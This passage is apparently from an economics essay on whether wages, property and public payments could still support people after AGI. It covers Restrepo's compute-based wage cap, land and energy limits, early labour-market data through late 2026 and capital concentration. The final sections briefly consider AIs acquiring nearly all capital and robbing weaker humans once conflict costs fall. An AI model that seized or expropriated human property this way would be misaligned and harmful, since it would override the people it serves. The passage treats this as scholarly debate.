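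Tabarrok also points out that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farm worker can drive a tractor, which is why farmers still earn a living although food is far cheaper than it used to be. This advantage lasts as long as a tractor with a driver is worth more than one that drives itself.

Tabarrok's best reply is that horses owned nothing, whereas people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. That spending protects a worker only if the owners want to buy what that worker sells.

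### Restrepo's cap on wages

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, models what work would pay after AGI. (Restrepo also sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) The model assumes that computers can do any valuable work, given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

The model divides work into bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which can stay at the same level while everything else expands. Restrepo suggests energy, food, logistics and science as bottlenecks, while hospitality, crafts and literature might be supplementary. If only people did the bottleneck work, it would limit the rest of the economy, so machines end up doing it, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because machines are more useful elsewhere.

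This changes how people and computers combine. Today they multiply each other's output, since an accountant with a computer gets far more done than either would alone. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, the two simply add up. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck,

Y = v × (Q + H)

Hiring someone whose job would take ten units of compute is like having ten more units. A worker therefore earns the output from one unit of compute multiplied by the number of units needed to replace them, in whichever of their possible jobs is hardest for a computer. Supplementary workers earn less than this, because employers would use machines if these workers cost more.

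Suppose an economy has 100 workers, one unit of compute can replace each of them, and a unit produces $20 of output an hour.

| Units of compute | Output per hour | Hourly wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4,000 | $20 | 50% |
| 900 | $20,000 | $20 | 10% |
| 99,900 | $2,000,000 | $20 | 0.1% |

No worker in the table gets poorer, even though the labour share falls towards zero. The labour share measures how workers do relative to the owners of machines. A fall in it does not by itself show whether people can support themselves, although it is often cited as a sign that they won't be able to.

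Restrepo also proves that average wages would be higher than before AGI. If a small group of workers set up a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they would earn their old wages there. Workers in a competitive economy already work where they add most, so they must be adding at least that much in their current jobs. If this is right, AGI can't make workers as a group worse off.

The proof compares the AGI economy with one that has no compute at all, so it does not show that wages would be higher than they are today. In *Discussion*, a published response to the model, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) say it is unclear whether workers would gain as today's partial automation became full automation. They note that pay has tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. They also say workers might not receive their marginal product if the owners of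 AI firms had overwhelming political power.

An average can also hide large losses for some workers. Suppose a surgeon earns $300 an hour because no software can operate, and then new software can do an hour of the surgery with $20 of compute. If compute is plentiful, the surgeon's wage immediately drops to $20 an hour. If compute is scarce, Restrepo expects a more gradual change, with machines taking the easiest tasks first and people moving to the tasks that remain. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis of computer vision which estimated that people would remain cheaper for many tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

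### What the cap might be in dollars

Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. Suppose that replacing a worker takes as many operations as the brain performs, and that a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second rents for $2 an hour. At the low estimate, an employer would need ten chips to replace the worker, so it would pay the worker at most $20 an hour. At the high estimate, it would need 1,000 chips and would pay at most $2,000 an hour.

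Nvidia's H100 is roughly such a chip, and it now rents for closer to $3 an hour than $2. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 on 28 November, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists $2.82. The figure depends on whether one counts actual transactions, which were at $2.74 in mid-October, or advertised prices, which had a median of $3.53 at the time, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $3 an hour, the caps become $30 and $3,000.

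The price history from SemiAnalysis doesn't support Patel's claim in the June interview that an H100 cost more to rent than three years earlier. One of its series fell from $6.62 in the second half of 2023 to about $2.80 by late 2025. But the fall then stopped, and the cheapest contracts it lists rose from about $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. That is unusual for a chip released in 2022, and it suggests that people are finding new uses for compute about as fast as manufacturers can supply it, which would tend to keep the cap from falling.

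The rental price matters much less than the hundredfold uncertainty about how many operations the brain performs, and the brain may be the wrong basis for comparison. A pocket calculator outperforms any accountant at arithmetic with a tiny fraction of those operations. If software could do a whole job with a thousandth of the operations in the low estimate, the cap would be three cents an hour.

AI also needs a robot body to do physical jobs. IDC's figures imply an average price of $29,600 for a humanoid robot. If the robot worked 5,000 hours a year for three years, it would add about $2 to the hourly cost, before repairs. For now, the difficulty is finding a robot that can do the job.

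Compute may stay scarce for some time. Using an estimate from early 2023, Restrepo puts the world's total at 10^21 operations a second, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even a hundred times as much could replace at most ten million of the world's more than three billion workers, if replacing each one took as much compute as a brain. Thompson and colleagues add that growth in compute could slow. The yearly improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52% around the turn of the century to 4% in 2015–18, though chips for AI have kept improving for longer. More efficient software could make up for slower growth in compute, and it would lower the cap on wages by reducing the compute needed to replace a worker.

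### Whether land and energy would become too expensive

A low wage in dollars isn't necessarily a problem if machines also make everything cheap. In the United States, only about 16 cents of each dollar spent on food goes to farmers. The rest pays for processing, transport, shops and restaurants, and much of it goes to labour that machines could do for less. A person earning $3 an hour might eat well if food cost a tenth of what it does now.

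The danger to people's livelihoods comes from scarce resources that machines can't make more of. Restrepo's proof about average wages assumes that only compute and human skill are scarce. But a zone without AGI would also need farmland and fuel, and would have to bid against the machine economy for them. Restrepo concedes this but expects the damage to be limited, because AGI would also help people obtain more energy and usable land. Thompson and colleagues reply that the result holds only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Barnett thinks the scarcity of these inputs will eventually make wages too low to live on. Barnett and Restrepo agree that competition from machines limits what a person can earn, but they disagree mainly about whether the cost of staying alive will rise above that limit.

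Barnett's formula shows how it could. Landowners, like workers, receive their marginal product, so the rent on a unit of land is *c* · Y/W and the wage is *a* · Y/L. Dividing one by the other gives the amount of land that an hour's wage will rent:

wage / rent = (*a*/*c*) · (W/L)

The amount of land an hour's wage can rent does not depend on technology or capital. If labour grows a thousandfold, an hour's wage rents a thousandth as much land, even in the row of the earlier table where the wage itself was unchanged. Better technology can help only by reducing the land a person needs, for example through higher crop yields. Restrepo notes in a footnote that wages and rents together would still rise, so people as a group would gain. A farmer who owned the fields would do very well, but a tenant would not.

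Rough figures suggest that a person and a machine competing for land would need similar amounts of it. The human body runs on about 100 watts. A hectare of wheat with an average yield feeds about 15 people at that rate, so one person needs a little under 700 square metres. Ten H100s, the low estimate for replacing a worker, draw about 7,000 watts before cooling. A hectare of solar panels produces about 90,000 watts averaged over day and night, so the chips need a little under 800 square metres.

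The two are about equal because panels capture far more of the sunlight than wheat does. At the high estimate, the chips would need 100 times more land. But people want more than wheat, and they work only about 40 hours of a 168-hour week. Chips are also improving, and if the energy they use per operation halved every two or three years, they would need a tenth as much land within seven to ten years. A landowner might then earn more by renting out land to power machines than to feed people.

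But machines don't need farmland. Solar panels covering the Sahara would generate more than 20 times the electricity the world now uses, and there are other sources of energy. Electricity use would have to double four or five times to exceed what the Sahara alone could supply. Recent doublings have taken decades, though a machine economy that grew very fast could get there much sooner. Until then, farmland would become ruinously expensive only if people chose to put the machines there. Governments could forbid that, and the famine in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario would happen only if they didn't.

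A shortage of land looks like a weak reason to expect wages below subsistence in the next 20 years, but it is much harder to dismiss over a century or more. Barnett's other mechanism, in which AGIs multiply faster than factories and roads, could push wages that low sooner. So could a sharp drop in the compute needed to replace a worker, if rents and food prices fell more slowly than pay.

### Goods that people want other people to make

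The cap might not apply to some work because customers want a person to do it. Chess programs have beaten the best players for decades, but people still pay more to watch humans play than to watch programs. Thompson and colleagues make the same point about sport, where human struggle is much of the attraction. Restrepo thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch in most services, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better doctor because the doctor was a machine. Probably few would, but the example favours Restrepo's view because patients mostly want to get well.

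Trammell works out how far this demand could go in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose people's satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human work only one, so people in this example don't strongly prefer human work. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before. If the amount of human work (L) stays at 1, people spend about 9% of their income on it when the amount of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. The share rises because people eventually have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them, while human work stays scarce.

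Trammell nonetheless expects the labour share to approach zero, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same formula to predict that people would tire of horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything on singers. Instead, people got cars and smartphones. If new goods raise the limit on what machines can offer as fast as output grows, the share of spending that goes to human work falls. In another of Trammell's formulas, that share is about 1% when the limit and output are both 100.

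Customers' limited time is another obstacle to paid human work. A passenger who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even for free, because either ride takes the same half hour. Trammell thinks wages could conceivably fall to zero if machines offer better ways to spend nearly every hour, although wages rise in the most straightforward models.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas is more hopeful about what he calls the relational sector, where the customer is paying partly for the person. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, waiters and artists. In one experiment, people bid for art prints that were either the only copy or one of many. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21% more. Imas also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and that the gap is wider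 for eating out, entertainment and education.

The experiment is about owning something exclusive, so it is only indirect evidence about nurses or waiters. The spending figures have a different weakness, which is that rich people hire tutors and eat in restaurants today partly because no machine does those jobs as well. Nobody knows how much of that spending would continue if one did, and Imas told Patel that the data needed to find out do not exist. He also accepted that people differ from horses in this respect only if replacing the person makes the product worth less to the customer.

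Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that the rich have outspent the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet performers' share of spending is still close to zero, even though societies have become hundreds of times richer. This is a strong objection to predicting the future from what the rich buy today. It is weaker against Imas's broader list, because by his count the jobs on it employ nearly 50 million Americans.

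Imas claims only that the labour share won't fall to zero, but that could be enough for a livelihood. If the economy grew a thousandfold and human work received 1% of it instead of about 60%, total pay would still be about 17 times what it is now. Even so, many people might not earn enough to live on if a few stars collected most of the money, as they do in music and sport, or if the growth pushed up the price of land.

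People who buy human work also need an income. If everyone spends 20% of their income on human work and the rest on machine-made goods, each $100 that workers earn leads to only $20 of earnings for other workers. The other $80 goes to the owners of machines and land. If people receive $100 from property or public payments, human work earns $20 in the first round of spending, $4 in the next, and $25 over all rounds. Without such payments, workers' earnings shrink toward zero with each round. People therefore could not make a living just by serving one another. They would depend on customers who had other money, and on what those customers liked.

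Imas acknowledges that poor countries are in a worse position, because many of them have grown by making standard goods for rich ones. If a machine can sew shirts for less, a woman in Dhaka who sews them for customers in Paris could lose that work. She never meets those customers, so she can't offer them a personal service instead, and her neighbours may be too poor to pay for one.

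## What jobs and pay show so far

AI has put few people out of work so far, but employers have been hiring fewer young people for the jobs it can help with most. Models of wages after AGI assume systems that can do every job. Nobody has built such a system, so records of jobs and pay can show only how employers have responded to weaker ones.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which updates a study first published in August 2025. It uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers in any month.

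Occupations are ranked by exposure, a score for how much of a job a language model could speed up. A task counts fully if the model alone could at least halve the time it takes, and half if the model would need extra software to do so. The score describes what AI could help with, whether or not anyone in the job uses it. Software development and customer service score high, and most manual jobs score low.

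Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

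Employers did this by hiring fewer people rather than firing more. Young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has changed little, but the records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

The most direct evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. Among the youngest workers, employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks to Claude, with no similar pattern in occupations where people mainly work with it.

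Some of the gap probably has other causes. Exposed jobs tend to need degrees, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues allow for this, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, or AI may be best at replacing the knowledge that universities teach. A recent version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) somewhat supports the second explanation. In the occupations where exposure had grown most, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 9% between early 2023 and early 2026, but by about 15% among those without a bachelor's degree, which a problem confined to graduates would not explain.

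Employers have also cut back on young workers for reasons other than AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses public data to compare young and older workers in exposed and other industries. By the end of 2025, young people's relative employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16%. The same measure fell by about 15% in the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and by about 18% in the 2008–09 recession and its aftermath.

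In those recessions, however, exposed industries also cut older workers. This time their employment of older workers held steady or rose slightly, so an ordinary downturn is a less convincing explanation. Meng and Chen still conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI. I can't confidently put a number on AI's share from the two studies, but the pattern of use makes it unlikely that AI played no part.

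### Why other studies find little effect

Studies of the whole workforce mostly find no unusual changes. Brookings, a Washington think tank, and the Budget Lab at Yale found that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI barely changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that Yale's update of 14 October 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed.

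These findings conflict less with the payroll study than they seem to. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall in that group comes to about 1% of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss in a national total. Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out graduates who have never had a job, because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job.

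Fairlie and Wu's (2026) results in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* are harder to reconcile with the payroll study because they measure graduates directly. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result. Graduates who cannot get a job exposed to AI may be taking other jobs, which would fit the payroll data, where total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only about 2%. If so, these graduates have so far had a worse start to their careers, which may lower their pay for years, but they have not lost their livelihoods.

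The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed young workers for 2022–24, while the payroll records show a gap of 13 points. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ mainly in education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so the sample may miss young people who found work at new, small companies. The 19% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to office work at established firms but probably too high for the whole economy.

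Evidence from Europe is similar. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively employed about as many people as other firms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a British study in which highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, especially of juniors, and a Danish study that found no discernible effect on total employment. A purely American cause, such as a change in US tax rules, would not explain the French and British results.

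Freelancers felt the effects sooner than employees. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, writing jobs on one online platform fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Another study found that demand for freelance machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. A client can stop ordering articles at once, whereas an employer usually waits for existing staff to leave.

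### The American economy in late 2026

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Revisions removed another 78,000 jobs from the September and October figures (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November and*, 2026).

Unemployment nevertheless fell to 4.0%, partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000. The unemployment rate can fall when people give up looking for work, because they no longer count as unemployed. But in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that with net immigration close to zero, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment from rising. Slow job growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is replacing people.

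Average hourly pay was $38.10, up 3.0% in a year before inflation, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026). An hour's pay therefore bought more only if prices rose by less than 3.0%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Pay would have matched that growth only if inflation was about 0.9% or lower, and inflation was well above that in every year from 2021 to 2025. Workers have probably received less than a proportional share of the recent gains in output per hour.

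A 2.1% rise in productivity is close to the average since the Second World War. If AI had taken over a tenth of all working hours while output stayed the same, that alone would have raised output per hour by 11%, or about 3.6% a year if spread over three years. Replacement on that scale would be hard to miss in the productivity figures, and there is no sign of it there.

### Why employees' share of income has fallen below half

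Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic income is all the income from production in a country, before deducting for equipment wearing out. International Business Times reported in December that the third-quarter figure put 2026 on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees' share was below half.

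The 49.6% figure is a narrower measure than the labour share of about 60% that economists often quote. Of every $100 of American income, roughly $50 goes to employees, $7 to the self-employed and $6 to taxes on production and imports, such as sales taxes and tariffs. The 49.6% figure counts only the employees' share as pay. A broader measure might also count $5 of the self-employed income as pay and leave the taxes out of the total, which gives 55/94, or about 59%. Comparing 49.6% today with 60% from an older article would therefore wrongly suggest that labour's share had collapsed.

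Employees' share of gross income has still fallen from about 58% in 1970, but most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Higher tariffs could have lowered it further, because they add to measured income without going to workers or owners. So could weak competition, which lets firms keep more of their revenue as profit. The AI boom can also lower the share without replacing any workers. Chip makers have earned enormous profits, and the chips in data centres lose their value within a few years, which adds to the depreciation included in gross income. In Restrepo's model, the share can fall a long way without any worker getting poorer.

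### Mathematics

Mathematics is a useful test because machines have matched its core skill. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), language models can produce a decent research result within an hour, with little or no human help. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, after about six weeks of work with Claude.

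Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months, while 9% said it had risen, according to Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). About 76% expected AI to make a tenure-track job harder to get. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81% had considered changing their plans because of AI, though only about 8% had decided to.

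The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread to nearly 60 institutions, most of them American. People chose whether to answer, and those upset about AI had more reason to, so the percentages may overstate how gloomy mathematicians in general are. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and everyone answered before the Riemann proof. More importantly, the survey measured what people expected, not whether they had lost jobs or pay.

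Their fear has a clear economic basis. In DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, one respondent compares paying a postdoc $40,000 a year with giving a professor $2,000 of AI use. That comparison leaves out teaching, which universities also need people to do. DeepTech expects that need to protect the current generation for a few years.

Senior mathematicians have suggested that people could move into explaining machine-produced proofs. More than half of the respondents would rather leave than do only that, and some doubted that anyone would pay for it. Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful, and think departments should hire people for their judgment and understanding and assess them through talks and discussion as well as papers. That would change who gets a job, but the number of jobs depends on how much universities and funders want human understanding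 for its own sake. American departments make many offers in winter, so the first real evidence should arrive in spring 2027.

### Manual work

Young people's employment has grown in the jobs least exposed to AI, where men mostly do manual labour and women mostly work in cleaning and health care. But the exposure scores cover only language models, so this growth is not evidence of how robots would affect these jobs.

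The longest record of how automation affects jobs and pay comes from factories. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) studied American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007 and estimated that one more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. German firms mostly kept their existing workers and hired fewer young ones, much as American employers now seem to be doing in office jobs.

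Warehouses may follow the same path. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, when it employed about 1.5 million people. That October, The New York Times reported on internal documents in which the company's robotics team hoped to avoid hiring more than 600,000 people in the United States by 2033. Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture. American transport and warehousing lost 13,000 jobs in November 2026, according to Xinhua, while manufacturing gained 13,000 and health care 17,000. These monthly changes are small for sectors that employ millions, and robots may not have caused any of them.

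Driving has changed in only a few places. By the spring of 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo had taken about a quarter of ride-hailing revenue in the part of San Francisco where it operated. Late that year it had about 2,500 cars nationwide, while the United States has around two million heavy-truck drivers. Local ride-hailing drivers could lose income long before the national figures changed.

In care work, robots have so far added to human labour. Karen Eggleston and colleagues (2021) studied Japanese nursing homes, using differences in local subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. Regular nurses earned less per month, possibly because they did less of the burdensome work. Many of these robots helped staff lift or monitor residents,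 so staff still had to do the rest of the work.

All of this evidence concerns machines that do a few tasks each. A worker displaced by a welding robot could move to a job that no robot could do, but a general-purpose robot would leave fewer such jobs.

### Signs that wages were failing as a livelihood

New technology has always put some people out of work, and many of them never regained their old pay. People could still live on wages because other work appeared. The following observations would help distinguish that process from one in which wages generally stop providing a livelihood.

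| What to watch | Ordinary technological change | Wages failing as a livelihood |
|---|---|---|
| People who lose jobs to machines | Most find other work, though often for less | Few find work that covers their living costs, even while the economy grows |
| Occupations affected | Some shrink while others grow | Most shrink, including manual jobs and jobs for experienced people |
| Typical pay | Buys at least as much food and housing over time | Buys less, while output per hour rises quickly |
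| Pay in a job that machines can do | Depends on what other employers offer | Follows the falling cost of running the machines |
| New kinds of work | People do most of it | Machines do most of it from the start |

The share of people aged 25 to 54 with a job is a good measure of the first two, because it leaves out most students and retired people. In the United States it fell from about 80% to 75% around the recession of 2007–09 and took roughly a decade to recover. A fall of that size during a boom would be new, and much stronger evidence than another drop in the labour share.

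The earliest warning may come from whether new kinds of jobs keep appearing. David Autor and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of job that did not exist in 1940. New kinds of jobs still seem to be appearing. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. The first figure may be too low, because people can't report jobs that employers decided not to advertise. The survey's example of a new job was labelling data for AI systems, work that models can increasingly do themselves.

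## Living from property and public payments

Fewer than half of Americans have a job. The others live on savings, pensions, public payments or a relative's wages, and many of them live well. But a whole society has never lived this way, because most of this support comes from somebody's work. Parents feed children out of their salaries, and taxes on today's workers pay for most state pensions. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out that rich countries raise most of their tax revenue from labour income, which could shrink just when people need redistribution most.

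If machines did nearly all the work, the income from it would still go to somebody. People could receive a part of it in several ways:

- Dividends and interest require owning enough. Drawing $20,000 a year takes $500,000 of savings at a 4% return, but only $100,000 at the 20% that a fast-growing machine economy might offer.
- Rent requires land or a building that somebody with money wants to use.
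- Public payments require a government that can raise the money and still chooses to pay people whose work it no longer needs.
- Charity requires only a donor, but the donor can stop at any time.

### From complements to substitutes

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn better returns, wealth becomes more concentrated with each generation unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

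Trammell and Patel begin with a worker who has two hands and gets little use from a third hammer. Capital and labour have been complements: each is worth more when the other is plentiful. When owners accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and workers became more valuable, so wages rose. This kept capital's share of income in rich countries between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 77 studies which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarcer of the two.

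Full automation would end this, because a robot that needs no operator stays useful however many robots there are. Capital would therefore substitute for labour, and owners could keep accumulating it without driving down their own returns. Nearly all income would eventually go to them, and a person's income would depend on what they own.

A standard formula shows how much turns on the change. Let K be capital, L labour and σ the elasticity of substitution between them. With ρ = 1 − 1/σ and a constant *a*,

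capital share = *a*K^ρ / (*a*K^ρ + (1 − *a*)L^ρ)

Capital's share of income falls as capital accumulates if σ is below 1 and rises if σ is above 1. Suppose capital's share starts at 40% and the number of workers stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after capital grows tenfold | After it grows a hundredfold | Wage after it grows a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.7% | 2.7 times higher |
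| 2 | 68% | 87% | 4.6 times higher |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 87% | 99% | Unchanged |

In the middle row, workers' share of income falls from 60% to 13% while their pay more than quadruples. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high after full automation. They predict extreme inequality, but showing that workers would go hungry requires a separate argument, such as Barnett's about scarce land.

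### How unequal incomes could become

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average gap between the incomes of two people chosen at random, divided by twice the average income. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and approaches 1 as one person's share approaches all of the income. In a village of ten people where one receives all the income, it is 0.9. The coefficient doesn't measure living standards, so it wouldn't change if everyone's income rose tenfold.

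Trammell and Patel put the US Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About 25% of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The richest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect it to exceed 0.75, because the assets likely to gain most are shares, which few people own, and stakes in private companies, which even fewer can buy. As an illustration, not an estimate, they suggest the income Gini might settle at 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate, earned the same return, paid the same tax rate and had no sudden losses. A society would have a Gini of 0.95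 if 5% of people shared all the income equally and the rest had none.

In practice the rich would probably save more and earn more on their savings, so the gap would keep widening. Suppose one family earns 8% and reinvests all of it, while another earns 6% and spends half. The ratio of their fortunes doubles about every 15 years. In the past, new entrepreneurs overtook old fortunes, and heirs squandered what they inherited. Trammell and Patel expect new entrepreneurs to stop overtaking old fortunes once the best entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns. They also expect heirs to squander fortunes less often as rich people use trusts to stop them from spending the money.

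### Houses, and countries with little capital

Real estate makes up about half of the wealth held by the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house an almost uniquely bad asset to own during a boom in automation. Nobody needs it to make chips, robots or electricity, and the very rich, who might bid up the price of a beautiful beach, won't want it. Its land is worth little by itself, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the value comes from the building, which wears out, and from being close to other people, which would matter less if nobody commuted to a job.

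People who own their homes outright would still have shelter without wages, and would be much safer than tenants. But they would need money for food, repairs and property tax, and could raise less than they can now by selling or letting their homes.

Poor countries have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average than rich ones because they had many workers whom better equipment could quickly make more productive. If machines replaced workers, equipment would be just as productive in a country without workers, so each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

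In Patel's June 2026 interview, Trammell suggested that poor countries start investing in the world economy now, either through a national fund or by subsidizing their citizens' share purchases. The advice is sensible, but a poor country can follow it only on a small scale. Buying $1,000 of shares for every Nigerian would cost roughly as much as Nigeria produces in a year.

### What critics dispute

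In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. He reasons that people save only if the return compensates them for waiting and for their machines going out of date. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, an additional machine has to earn at least 33% a year. For capital to outgrow labour without limit, each new machine would have to earn that much however many already existed. Fast progress makes this harder because it makes existing machines obsolete sooner. Albrecht thinks accumulation might instead stop with capital earning 70% or 80% of income.

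That would still be a very unequal society. If 80% of income came from capital, with a Gini of 0.75, and the rest from wages, with a Gini of 0.4, and people ranked in the same order in both, the overall Gini would be 0.68, above South Africa's record. Albrecht's argument is a good reason to doubt that labour's share will vanish, but a weaker reason to expect ownership to matter less than Trammell and Patel think.

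In *Dos Capital*, a reply to their essay, Mowshowitz says the conclusion follows easily from the assumptions, but that several of these are doubtful and unstated. He says the argument requires humans to remain the main owners of capital, make sound decisions among machines that outthink them, and have their property respected indefinitely. He expects that AIs would end up with nearly all the capital if they were allowed to own any.

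Mowshowitz also denies that inequality would be the main problem even if those assumptions held. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing in a world where somebody else owned galaxies, though he agrees that people have good reason to fear wealth that buys power. He worries more that people without capital or useful labour would live on charity, public or private, or die. A very small tax could pay for their support. Giving every American $20,000 a year would take about 22% of what the United States now produces, but about 2% if output grew tenfold. There would then be enough to feed everyone, but the recipients would have no way to insist on payment.

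### Whether the strong respect the property of the weak

Shares and land titles are worth something only if those with power respect them. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky comparing human property claims on a superintelligence to writing a claim of ownership on an index card and waving it at the sea.

The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. His *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) compares living among superior machines to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees need the locals to obey laws that protect property, but not to share their tastes. Hanson expects machines to want such laws to keep the peace among themselves. If the same laws covered humans, people could prosper in a world they barely understood.

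Matthew Barnett, though pessimistic about wages, has argued in online essays that AIs with aims unlike ours would generally trade and compromise with people, because war is destructive and its outcome uncertain. A small human share of wealth might even be safer than a large one. If people owned 1% of everything, an AI would gain at most 1% by robbing them, so a conflict that destroyed 2% would not be worth starting. However, an AI would lose less by robbing people as they grew weaker, and it would profit from the theft once its losses were smaller than what they owned.

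The Cherokee are a hard test case for Hanson's argument. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution and treaties in which the United States recognised their land. When Georgia tried to take it, the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that the state's laws had no force there. Georgia gave the land to its own citizens by lottery anyway. In 1838 the army drove out about 16,000 Cherokee, of whom perhaps a quarter died. Georgians went on respecting each other's property titles, including those to farms taken from the Cherokee, so a strong group can evidently keep property law for itself while denying it to a weaker one.

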